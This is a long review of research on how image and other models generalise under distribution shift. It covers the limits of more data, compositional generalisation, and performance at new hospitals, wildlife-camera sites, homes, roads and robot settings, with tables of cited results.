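Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that did not contribute to the training set. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one. A developer who reached 95% by adding images would therefore still know very little about the model's accuracy at the new hospital.

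The line also fit poorly when the team added random noise to CIFAR-10 images: it accounted for only 44% of the variation. As their theory predicts, that rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images.

A broader survey found that straight lines are not the typical case. For *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 versions, and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. They saw four patterns:

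- On some pairs, such as clip art and sketches, the two accuracies rose together.
- On others, such as sketches and photographs, networks with nearly the same familiar accuracy had very different shifted accuracy.
- Networks trained on infographics all did badly on quick doodles, however accurate they were on infographics.
- Between two wildlife-camera locations, there was no clear relationship.

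Accuracy on familiar images was still the best single predictor of accuracy on shifted images that the researchers found among measurements on familiar data. They never saw accuracy on shifted images systematically fall as accuracy on familiar images rose, so they recommended maximising the latter. The infographics are the discouraging case for a developer deciding whether to collect more images, because a gain on familiar images may bring no gain on the new ones.

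### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, using between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The trend was clearer with a training method that pushes networks to rely on different features. They also found that accuracy on familiar and new data was inversely related, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including *Waterbirds*.

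Wenzel and colleagues could have missed the falling trends because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the trends disappeared, and the plot looked like the one Wenzel and colleagues had published.

This happens because a cue, like the grass behind the horses, helps in one population and misleads in the other. These experiments varied how networks were trained and which features they used, but not the number of images. They show that improving accuracy on familiar images can reduce accuracy under shifted conditions, but not that a larger collection would have that effect.

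Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested the effect of dataset size directly, though only in a simulation. They trained a simple linear classifier on artificial data in which some labels were wrong and many features were irrelevant to the right answer. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on familiar data and fell on shifted data. When the labels were all correct, adding data did not lower accuracy on shifted data.

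If 1% of labels are wrong, a dataset of 1 million images contains 10,000 wrong labels, and one of 100 million contains 1 million. A model that fits every training label must also fit the wrong ones, which it does by giving weight to irrelevant features. This adds little error while those features follow the same patterns as in training, but it causes errors when the patterns change.

Sanyal and colleagues took real satellite images, made half the labels unreliable and linked the correct labels to regions of the world. Among the more than 400 networks tested, those that had memorised the noisy labels tended to be less accurate in shifted conditions the more accurate they were in familiar ones. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean, or when the networks had not memorised the noisy ones. Half is an extreme level of noise, although about a fifth of JFT-300M's labels are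 wrong. Memorising is also less likely when a network sees each image only once, as Wang and colleagues' networks did with the full 100 billion.

More recent evidence that extra data can do harm comes from tables of numbers instead of images. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) covers eight datasets with natural shifts and up to about ten million training examples. On several of them, more training data made neural networks better on familiar data but worse on shifted data when the researchers used familiar data to choose which version of each network to keep. Which data they used for this choice mattered more as the training sets grew.

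## Whether networks can combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways

Many of the conditions missing from a dataset are new pairings of things it does contain. A dataset might include thousands of wheelbarrows, and thousands of objects photographed from below, but no wheelbarrow photographed from below. Researchers call the ability to handle such pairings compositional generalisation. The counting argument is weaker to the extent that networks have this ability.

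Ten objects and 10 viewpoints can be paired in 100 ways. A training set might cover 30 of these pairings, with each object shown from three viewpoints and each viewpoint used for three objects. A network that learned objects and viewpoints separately would have 20 things to learn, all of them present in the training images, while 70 of the 100 pairings would be new to a network that learned each pairing as a separate pattern.

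Suppose the second network errs on 5% of images from the 30 pairings it was trained on and 60% of images from the other 70. If all pairings are equally common in use, its overall error is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 60, or 43.5%. More images of the same 30 pairings could remove at most 1.5 points of that, unless the network also learned from them to recombine. A network that recombined perfectly would have an overall error of 5%. As properties are added, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of separate values. Adding 10 kinds of lighting makes 1,000 combinations but only 30 separate values.

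Recombination can help only when the dataset contains the elements to be combined. The CLIP models trained without drawings lacked the whole style, rather than particular combinations of style and object, so their poor results on drawings are weak evidence about whether networks can recombine familiar elements.

### Cars from new angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, built grids of this kind. One grid had five car models seen from five ranges of angle, in realistic computer-rendered streets. Another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six sides. Two more had handwritten digits, one with nine positions and the other with nine sizes. In each grid, the team set aside one cell per row and column for testing. They trained networks to name both the object and the viewpoint,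 using more and more of the remaining cells.

The total number of training images stayed the same throughout. For the toy vehicles it was 70,000, or about 3,900 images per pairing with 18 trained pairings and about 2,300 with 30. On every grid, accuracy on the hidden pairings rose substantially with more trained pairings. Accuracy on new images of the trained pairings fell somewhat, since the network had fewer examples of each.

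More pairings might have helped only because they included angles closer to the hidden ones. To check, the team started with the pairings closest to the hidden cells and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the hidden cells still rose, so closeness can't explain the gain.

Madan and colleagues chose the size of each training set by adding images until accuracy on the hidden pairings stopped improving. For the rendered cars, this took only 3,400 images. Extra images of the same pairings seem to stop helping quite early, at least on a small grid.

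Network design also made a large difference. Two separate networks, one identifying the car and the other the viewpoint, did far better on hidden pairings than a single network that shared its layers between the two tasks. On trained pairings, the shared network did as well or slightly better. The number of neurons doesn't explain the separate networks' advantage, because they beat a shared network with eight times as many.

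To find out why, the team measured how specialised each neuron was. For a neuron that responds mainly to one car model,

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance).

Selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the neuron's average activity for its preferred car and b is its average for the others. Invariance is 1 minus the gap between its highest and lowest activity for the preferred car across the angles. A neuron that averages 0.9 for a Ford Thunderbird, ranging from 0.8 to 1.0, and 0.1 for other cars has a score of 0.8. If its activity for the Thunderbird were 1.0 from four of the five angles but 0.2 from the fifth, its score would be about 0.4. Scores rose as the networks saw more pairings, and were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that networks recombine well when they represent the object and the angle separately.

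### More images or more pairings

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of images and the number of pairings independently. In one experiment they coloured the 10 handwritten digits in 10 colours and kept the training set at 60,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, on pairings absent from training.

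| Pairings in training | Images per pairing | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 1,500 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 750 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

The ResNet's error fell from 34% to 5% when it was trained on twice as many pairings with half as many images of each. This comparison is less controlled than Madan and colleagues' because the test pairings also changed, from the 60 left out in the first row to the 20 left out in the second. The team also used the test pairings to pick the best version of each network, which makes all four scores look better than they should.

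The 66% is worse than it looks, because it averages accuracy on the digit with accuracy on the colour. A network that always got the colour right and guessed the digit would score 55%. Uselis and colleagues found that, in each of their datasets, networks predicted at least one property fairly well and often predicted the other badly.

To test the effect of the number of images alone, they used three values of each property and only one pairing for each value, as if every 1 were red, every 2 green and every 3 blue. Using four times as many images helped little, and accuracy on unseen pairings was still 60–80% lower than on trained ones. But this test is nearly impossible to pass, because a network that identified the digits by their colour would make no mistakes in training, and adding more red 1s would not correct this.

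Two other results are more informative. With photographs of real objects, the team trained on six of the nine possible pairings, so that neither property determined the other, and adding images again did not help. With abstract drawn shapes on a 14-by-14 grid, the transformer was trained on 13 of every 14 pairings. It scored 66.0% on the rest after training on 60,000 images and 57.3% after training on 120,000.

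Outside the laboratory, larger random collections of images also tend to contain more pairings of elements. Uselis and colleagues counted nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M and found that most pairings, such as "melted apple", were rare or absent. If an adjective and a noun each apply to one image in 10,000 and occur independently, their pairing appears in one image in 100 million, or about four times in a collection of 400 million and 1,000 times in a collection of 100 billion. A combination of three such elements would probably not appear even in the larger collection. The number of images needed to include a combination therefore rises steeply with the number of elements in it.

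### When two pairings per value are enough

A simple kind of internal representation would make most pairings unnecessary. Suppose the list of numbers that a network computes for an image is the sum of one list for its colour and another for its shape. Then

features(blue square) = features(blue circle) + features(red square) − features(red circle).

Anyone who had the features of the three images on the right could work out those of a blue square without seeing one. Uselis and colleagues prove that if features add up in this way, and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent of one another, a simple classifier needs only two pairings per value to label every other pairing correctly. On a 10-by-10 grid, 20 well-chosen cells would be enough for it to label the other 80 correctly.

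(The proof contains a small slip. It treats the 2n equations for the n colours and n shapes as having a unique solution, but one could add the same list to every colour and subtract it from every shape without changing any of the sums. The result survives, because the classifier needs only the sums, and a condition elsewhere in the proof fixes the choice.)

The theorem assumes that the network already computes additive features for pairings it has never seen. It does not specify how many training pairings this requires, and networks in the experiments needed many more than two per value. Networks trained on under 10% of pairings did no better than chance on the rest. Those trained on 25–75% usually got 60–80% right. The features became strongly additive, with the sums accounting for more than 80% of their variation, only when training included more than about 75% of pairings. Accuracy then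 passed 90% on most of the datasets.

### Starting from a network trained on a large collection

Those networks had learned only from the grid. A network that has already learned from millions of varied images might already have additive features and need far fewer pairings. Uselis and colleagues tested this by freezing several pretrained networks and training small classifiers on their features. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairings of the abstract shapes.

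| Network | 25% of pairings seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with labels | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet without labels | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

Across the datasets, all the pretrained networks did better than one trained from scratch. But they all still needed the pairings, and training on more images did not always lead to a better score. CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images as the ResNet-50 trained without labels, yet scored lower in every column. The abstract shapes are unlike anything people usually photograph or describe in captions, which may put CLIP at a particular disadvantage. On other datasets, CLIP was the best of the group at recognising colours, and DINOv2 was the best at recognising shapes.

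### Objects in unusual poses

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on 27,540 computer-rendered pictures of 17 everyday objects, such as a fire engine and a park bench, turned to angles at which people rarely see them. Nobody knows which of these poses appeared in the networks' training images, so the test may include combinations of object and pose that were rare in training as well as ones that were absent.

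Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower than when the same objects were upright. A large EfficientNet trained with 300 million JFT images had the smallest drop, 14.5 points, and networks trained on larger datasets generally lost less accuracy. Other factors also mattered. Networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images did not beat the large EfficientNet, whose training had included artificially rotated and slanted copies of its images. A much smaller EfficientNet trained on the same JFT images did no better than many networks trained on ImageNet-21K.

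Abbas and Deny then rotated objects and shrank them at the same time. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result:

accuracy on both changes ≈ accuracy when rotated × accuracy when shrunk.

Under this rule, combining two changes adds no difficulty beyond what each change causes alone, which is fairly good news for recombination. But accuracies multiply, so if the rule held for five changes, a network that was right 90% of the time under each would be right 59% of the time under all five. With 98% accuracy under each, it would be right 90% of the time. Modest progress on single changes could therefore bring large gains on combinations. In the actual test, even the best network's accuracy fell to about 75%.

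The drop was smaller for real objects. The networks scored on average 5.2 points lower on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had taken while walking around household and other common objects than on ImageNet-V2 pictures of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. However, these videos contain fewer strange views, because people who walk around an object such as a bicycle don't usually film it from underneath.

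### How people compare

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people and a range of models the same pictures of 51 objects without backgrounds. For each picture, the viewer chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%. Some people saw the picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, then a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing. All of them later repeated the test with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

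| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The choice of pictures exaggerates the networks' weakness. Ollikka and colleagues picked almost half of the rotated pictures because the large EfficientNet had got them wrong. The five image-only networks scored 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the rotated pictures EfficientNet had got right. The team puts EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. Weighting the two groups by that rate gives the five networks about 76%, far below what people achieve when they can take their time.

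The best of the five, trained on 3.6 billion images, scored only 70.1% on the rotated pictures. Ollikka and colleagues say that training set size made no difference to performance, which seems to contradict Abbas and Deny. But they had picked these five partly for being among the most robust networks in the earlier study. A comparison among the best performers can easily hide an effect visible across all 38.

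People needed time to recognise the rotated objects, which suggests that the brain does extra work on them. An ordinary image network performs the same number of steps on every picture. People limited to 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the networks but made different mistakes, so they weren't simply using the networks' method.

Gemini's score shows that a model can come close to people on this test, but the reason is unclear. Its training data may have included more pictures of rotated objects, or pictures of these same objects, since the three-dimensional models of them were available online. Gemini also received the two names with the picture and could have checked each name against it.

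Models have continued to improve since then. The best 2025 model in the earlier comparison recognised about 80% of ObjectNet's oddly positioned objects, though it had many possible answers instead of two. A related skill is working out which way an object faces. In *VISTA* (2026), a paper on planning camera angles, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the front of an appliance or one of its parts in 92.65% of 68 cases, compared with 55.88% for GPT-4o. The models saw each item from six standard directions, which made the task easier than recognising an object from a single strange view.

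### New tasks for a video model

Training on more examples can also improve a model's results on kinds of task it was not trained on. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tested this in video generation, not recognition. A model receives a picture and an instruction, such as to move a dot through a maze to a key and then to the matching door, and must produce a video of the solution. The researchers trained an existing model, Wan2.2, on up to 500,000 examples and scored it on new instances of 50 kinds of task from its training and on 50 kinds that were not in its training. A perfect score is 1.

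| Training examples | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The score on unfamiliar tasks almost doubled, so some of what the model learned carried over to them. But the gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks widened from 8 points to 15, and neither score improved after the first 200,000 examples.

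All the training examples came from a fixed set of task types, so the experiment was much like adding images to the same 30 cells of the grid. It did not test whether 500,000 examples of more varied tasks would have done better. The researchers also trained only a small set of parameters added to Wan2.2, which may explain part of the plateau. A second video model trained on the same data also levelled off, at a lower overall score.

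### More varied data or a different kind of network

These experiments may show that ordinary networks can combine familiar elements in new ways if their training data are varied enough. A standard ResNet-50 reached 95% on unseen pairings of digits and colours. If this interpretation is right, developers should focus on collecting new combinations.

Yuille and Liu argue that networks need a different structure, with explicit parts and rules like those in the compositional models they favour. Their example is the distorted, overlapping letters that websites use to block automated programs. A compositional model can identify a possible letter from visible fragments, then check whether another letter in front would explain the missing pieces. Such models did well on these puzzles, and much better than ordinary networks. Yuille and Liu accept that compositional models are hard to build, because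 the parts and rules must be learned and because this kind of checking requires a model of how objects produce images. In 2018, researchers had convincing models of that process for little more than faces, letters and regular textures.

The choice between the two readings depends largely on whether a network must be trained on a certain share of all combinations or on a certain number for each value. If it needs three quarters of them, as the experiments on small grids might suggest, varied data can't solve the problem for the computer-drawn object with 13 settings, because no dataset could hold three quarters of its 10^39 images. If it needs only a few pairings per value, the requirement grows slowly and large collections may meet it. Uselis and colleagues have some evidence for the second possibility. When they kept the number of pairings per value fixed and added values, the share of pairings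 in training fell, yet accuracy on the unseen ones rose. Their grids had only two labelled properties, though, and they expect more properties to make the task harder.

A network's structure also matters. When Madan and colleagues split one network into two, it combined familiar elements in new ways much better after learning from the same images. Yuille and Liu have a far larger change in mind, but ordinary networks have since become good at some of the tasks that Yuille and Liu thought would require it. In the LAION-C tests, for example, the EVA network recognised partly hidden objects much more often than people did, although it has no explicit list of parts and no rules for assembling them.

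## Evidence from hospitals, wildlife cameras, homes, roads and robots

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which colours, poses or styles to withhold. Hospitals that buy a diagnostic system and rangers who put a camera in a new wood cannot choose how their images differ from the training images. These are the shifts that users meet, but they change many things at once, which makes their causes hard to separate.

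### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. They mainly measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

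| Training X-rays | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the team pooled the test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both scored 0.931, far more than it scored at either hospital alone. It scored higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scored 0.861. A network could learn to do the same, since another network the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each.

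Zech and colleagues stress the fall from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana. The three Indiana scores are a more useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to add a second hospital's X-rays, and the network trained on both hospitals had the highest of the three. The extra data may have helped at the new hospital, but it brought no clear gain at the familiar ones. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, and the margins of error overlap.

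Another experiment kept the number of images fixed. The team assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In some groups the disease was equally common at both hospitals, and in others it was roughly ten times as common at one. Networks trained on the unequal groups scored higher on new X-rays from the two training hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. Developers who tested only at their own hospitals would have seen an improvement that other hospitals would not get.

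### Newer models at outside hospitals

In the best recent results, performance drops less on outside X-rays. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) further trained DINOv3 and other pre-trained networks on 153,255 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection and tested them on two outside collections. On a scale of 100, the AUC was 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than in the internal tests. The NIH and Mount Sinai networks had lost 5.5 and 8.5 points on each other's X-rays. The comparison is loose because the newer study averaged over seven labels, while the earlier figures were for pneumonia alone.

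*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the same kind of collections and found consistently poor performance on outside X-rays. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The AUC depends only on how a network ranks patients, but a clinic needs a yes-or-no answer, which requires a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a new hospital's scanner lowers every score by 0.3. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the network now misses a sick patient whose score would have been 0.7. In the 2025 study, measures that depend on the threshold fell much further than the AUC. The network that did best on one collection detected about one in 1,000 positive cases on another, while correctly clearing 99.9% of the negatives.

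A hospital can fix this kind of failure by resetting the threshold with some of its own X-rays, which takes far fewer images than retraining, but resetting can't fix a bad ranking. The size of the drop depended more on which two collections the researchers paired than on which network they used, so a good result at one outside hospital is weak evidence of a good result at another.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a ResNet-50 that screened X-rays for tuberculosis was nearly perfect on new images from its training source but performed much worse on two outside collections. The study also found that a large medical model, CheXficient, had trained on one of the collections used to evaluate it, and that the developers of other models had not documented their training data well enough to show whether the same had happened with theirs. A test on X-rays from an "outside" hospital may therefore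 use a collection the model trained on. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a system for hospitals in Thailand, reports that adapting a model to local X-rays closed much of the performance gap in the team's earlier work.

Accuracy at new hospitals drops more for tissue slides than in most X-ray results. *WILDS* includes a version of Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task, with 455,954 small image patches from five hospitals. Average accuracy was 93.2% at the hospitals in the training set and 70.3% at a new one, so the error rate rose from about 7% to 30%. Earlier research suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Despite the large number of patches, those used for training come from only three hospitals, so the network has about three examples of anything that stays the same within a hospital, such as its stain.

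Yuille and Liu expected medical images to be an exception, but medical images have had the same problem. The inside of the body may vary little, but the scanner, the stain and the mix of patients differ between hospitals, and all three affect a network's output. The hospital results don't support Yuille and Liu's counting argument either. The variation that caused the problem is between hospitals. There are thousands of hospitals, and a developer could collect images from a good share of them, but nobody could cover a similar share of 10^39 combinations.

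### Animals in front of new cameras

Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. No photographer chooses the shot, and the background at each site hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten of these camera sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same ten sites and at nine new sites in the same region with a similar mix of animals.

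| Input | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping, which removes most of the background, halved the error at new sites without any extra photographs. The error there was still more than twice the error at familiar sites, so the background can't be the only cause. The cameras also differed in flash, angle and distance from the animals.

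Adding more pictures from the same ten sites improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of each site's training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also plotted the error for each species against its number of training pictures. By their fitted lines, a species with 500 pictures had the same error at familiar sites as a species with 10,000 had at new ones. This factor of 20 is only a rough guide, because the lines fit loosely and compare common species with rare ones, which may differ in difficulty.

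More surprisingly, adding sites also did little, with performance at new sites stable from three training sites up to the maximum of ten. The team expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten.

The iWildCam task in *WILDS* has over 200 training cameras and 182 species. It uses the macro F1 score, which combines the share of each species' pictures that a network finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are right, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones. An ordinary network scored 47.0 out of 100 on new pictures from familiar cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new ones. Going from ten sites to 200 therefore does not on its own eliminate the drop in performance at new sites, though this task is also harder than Beery and colleagues', which had 15 classes. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a model trained on US camera pictures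 whose accuracy dropped to 81.8% on Canadian pictures of the same species.

Fergus (2026) reported in *Standing on Open Shoulders* how much local data a modern system needs. He fine-tuned DeepFaune, an openly released model for European wildlife built on DINOv2, to recognise 28 kinds of British animal. He then tested it on 20,212 photographs from a separate citizen-science project.

| Starting model | 4,270 training pictures | 42,719 training pictures |
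|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune, built on DINOv2 | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Newer DeepFaune, built on DINOv3 | 90.1% | 90.3% |

Ten times as many pictures from the same archive made no detectable difference to accuracy. The newer starting model gained one or two points, but even that gain vanished on the 1,850 test photographs from contributors with no pictures in the training archive. (About 5% of the original test photographs had turned out to be exact copies of pictures in the archive, so Fergus had removed every sequence that contained one.)

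Part of the explanation is that more animal pictures could not have prevented some of the mistakes. A separate program first finds the animal, then the fine-tuned network names it. In the released version of the system, the first program wrongly detected animals in 848 of the 2,857 empty test photographs, and the network named a species for each because it has no way to answer "nothing". These mistakes make up more than a third of the total.

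SpeciesNet, which Google trained on more than 65 million images, got 73.4% right on the same photographs when Fergus gave credit for the right group of animals. Its score was lower partly because it often gives only a broad family when its confidence is low. Still, on this test, a good general model further trained on a few thousand British pictures was more accurate than one trained on tens of millions from around the world.

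### What training on the web adds

In another *WILDS* task, FMoW, the network classifies the use of a building or piece of land in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. The main score is accuracy in the region of the world where the network does worst. *WILDS* notes that the dataset has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas.

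*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested a CLIP model on both tasks. The paper's own method limits how far fine-tuning can change CLIP's existing features.

| Model | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, later years, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network in *WILDS* | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.3% |
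| CLIP, zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 18.7% |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| CLIP, Morelli and colleagues' method | 49.6 | 38.1 | 42.8% |

Zero-shot CLIP did slightly better on the new cameras than on the familiar ones, which is unsurprising because it had trained on neither. Judged only by the drop in performance between the two, it would be the most robust model in the table, but it is too inaccurate to be useful for this task. It evidently learned little from its 400 million web images about dim, half-hidden animals in night-time photographs.

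Those web images became valuable once the model was also trained on pictures from wildlife cameras. After fine-tuning on the same kind of pictures used in each test, CLIP beat the ordinary network by several points on new cameras and by eight to ten points in FMoW's worst region. Neither kind of data could replace the other. Scores on new cameras are still more than ten points lower than on familiar ones.

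### The same number of images from different places

A low score at a new site could simply mean that the site is harder. To check this, *WILDS* also trained networks after replacing some of the training images with images from the test sites. This control changed the content of the training set but kept the number of images about the same.

| Task | Trained on other sites only | Some images swapped for ones from the test sites |
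|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| Finding ears of wheat in field photographs | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Naming the genetic treatment of cells in a microscope image | 29.9% | 39.8% |

The "sites" are later years for the satellite images, countries for the wheat, and separate experimental runs for the cells. Accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points with no increase in the number of images. Much of the original error came from what the training images lacked, though the new sites may also be difficult, since no score in the last column is high.

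These drops are larger than a developer should expect on average, because *WILDS* includes only datasets on which a shift substantially reduced performance.

Changing how a network learns can also reduce error without new images. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning once a shortcut, such as a hospital's stain, lets it fit most of its training images. They instead trained networks to model how images of each class look. To classify an image, the network adds random noise to it, tries to remove the noise once for each possible label, and picks the label that worked best. Because the network has to account for the whole image, it can't rely on the shortcut alone.

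On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital rose from 78.3% with an ordinary network to 90.8% with the new kind, which cuts the error by more than half. In FMoW's worst region, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.8%. In each comparison, both networks were trained from scratch on the same images. The new networks were much larger, but making the ordinary ones larger did not help in the team's tests on another dataset. The method is currently too slow for practical use because the network must process every picture many times for every possible label. Still, it shows that a limited collection may contain more useful information than ordinary training extracts.

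### Homes in different countries

Household objects look different in different homes. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) ran commercial recognition services on the Dollar Street photographs and found them about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some objects took different forms, such as soap that comes as a bar in one home and in a pump bottle in another. Others appeared in unexpected surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

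In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2024), Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues tested nearly 100 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE to see whether later progress had fixed this. As models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy on the usual shifted tests, such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, rose up to 2.5 times as fast as their accuracy on the household photographs. The accuracy gap between regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

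The gap in that last finding widened even though accuracy rose on both sides of it, because progress has helped some people much more than others. Wang and colleagues' experiments with 100 billion images fit this pattern, since a hundredfold increase in web images left the gap between rich and poor homes as wide as before.

Richards and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a model on household photographs from a more representative mix of places. This reduced the differences between regions by more than two-thirds. The model must already have had most of the features needed to recognise the objects, but its original last layer did not weight them correctly.

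### Ordinary driving and rare dangers

One of the mildest shifts in *WILDS* was between road scenes in New York and California. *WILDS* trained a network on 53,277 photographs taken from cars in New York and tested it on 9,477 from California. The network had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, bicycles and traffic lights, appeared in each photograph. Its accuracy was 87.9% in New York and 86.9% in California.

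The result is encouraging but easy to read too much into, because most pictures contain no bus or motorcycle, and a network can do well on questions about them by answering "no". *WILDS* suggests that harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each object, would show a bigger drop.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, studied a much larger collection, about 500,000 hours of driving data, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Their models predict how cars and pedestrians will move and plan a route among them. Performance improved as a power law in the computing power used for training, and the models also drove better in simulation. The best use of extra computing power was to increase model size about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. Recordings of other people's cars also helped the models plan for Waymo's own, so the models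 can learn more from each hour on the road.

These models work from a processed description of the scene, so the study is only indirect evidence about images. Its main curves also cover driving in general, without separating familiar cities from new ones.

A curve for average driving also can't show what happens in the rarest situations. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*. Dangerous events are so uncommon that nearly all driving data contain no information about them, so they rarely influence a network's training. If one scene in a million is dangerous and a network learns from 1,000 scenes at a time, about 999 of every 1,000 training adjustments include no dangerous scenes.

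Half a million hours of driving at 25 miles an hour covers 12.5 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, put the US death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 12.5 million miles would include about 0.14 deaths. A collection of that size can hold many near misses and minor collisions, and developers can stage or simulate more serious crashes, but recording more traffic is a very slow way to learn about fatal ones.

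### Robots in new rooms

The robot experiments come closest to a clear answer because the researchers could decide how many places to visit. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues trained robots to copy human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and separately varied the number of settings (such as rooms), objects and demonstrations. They then ran more than 15,000 trials with real robots.

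Robots' performance in new settings with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training settings and objects. More demonstrations in the same setting helped at first but eventually made almost no difference. The team concluded that developers should collect a modest number of demonstrations in each of as many places as possible, using a different object in each.

The researchers tested the advice on two further tasks. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. Each robot learned a single short task, so the figure does not apply to a general household robot. A robot can also fail because it moves badly, even when it sees correctly. But the comparison between more places and more repetitions is fair, since the robot and the learning method stayed the same.

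### Same sites or new ones?

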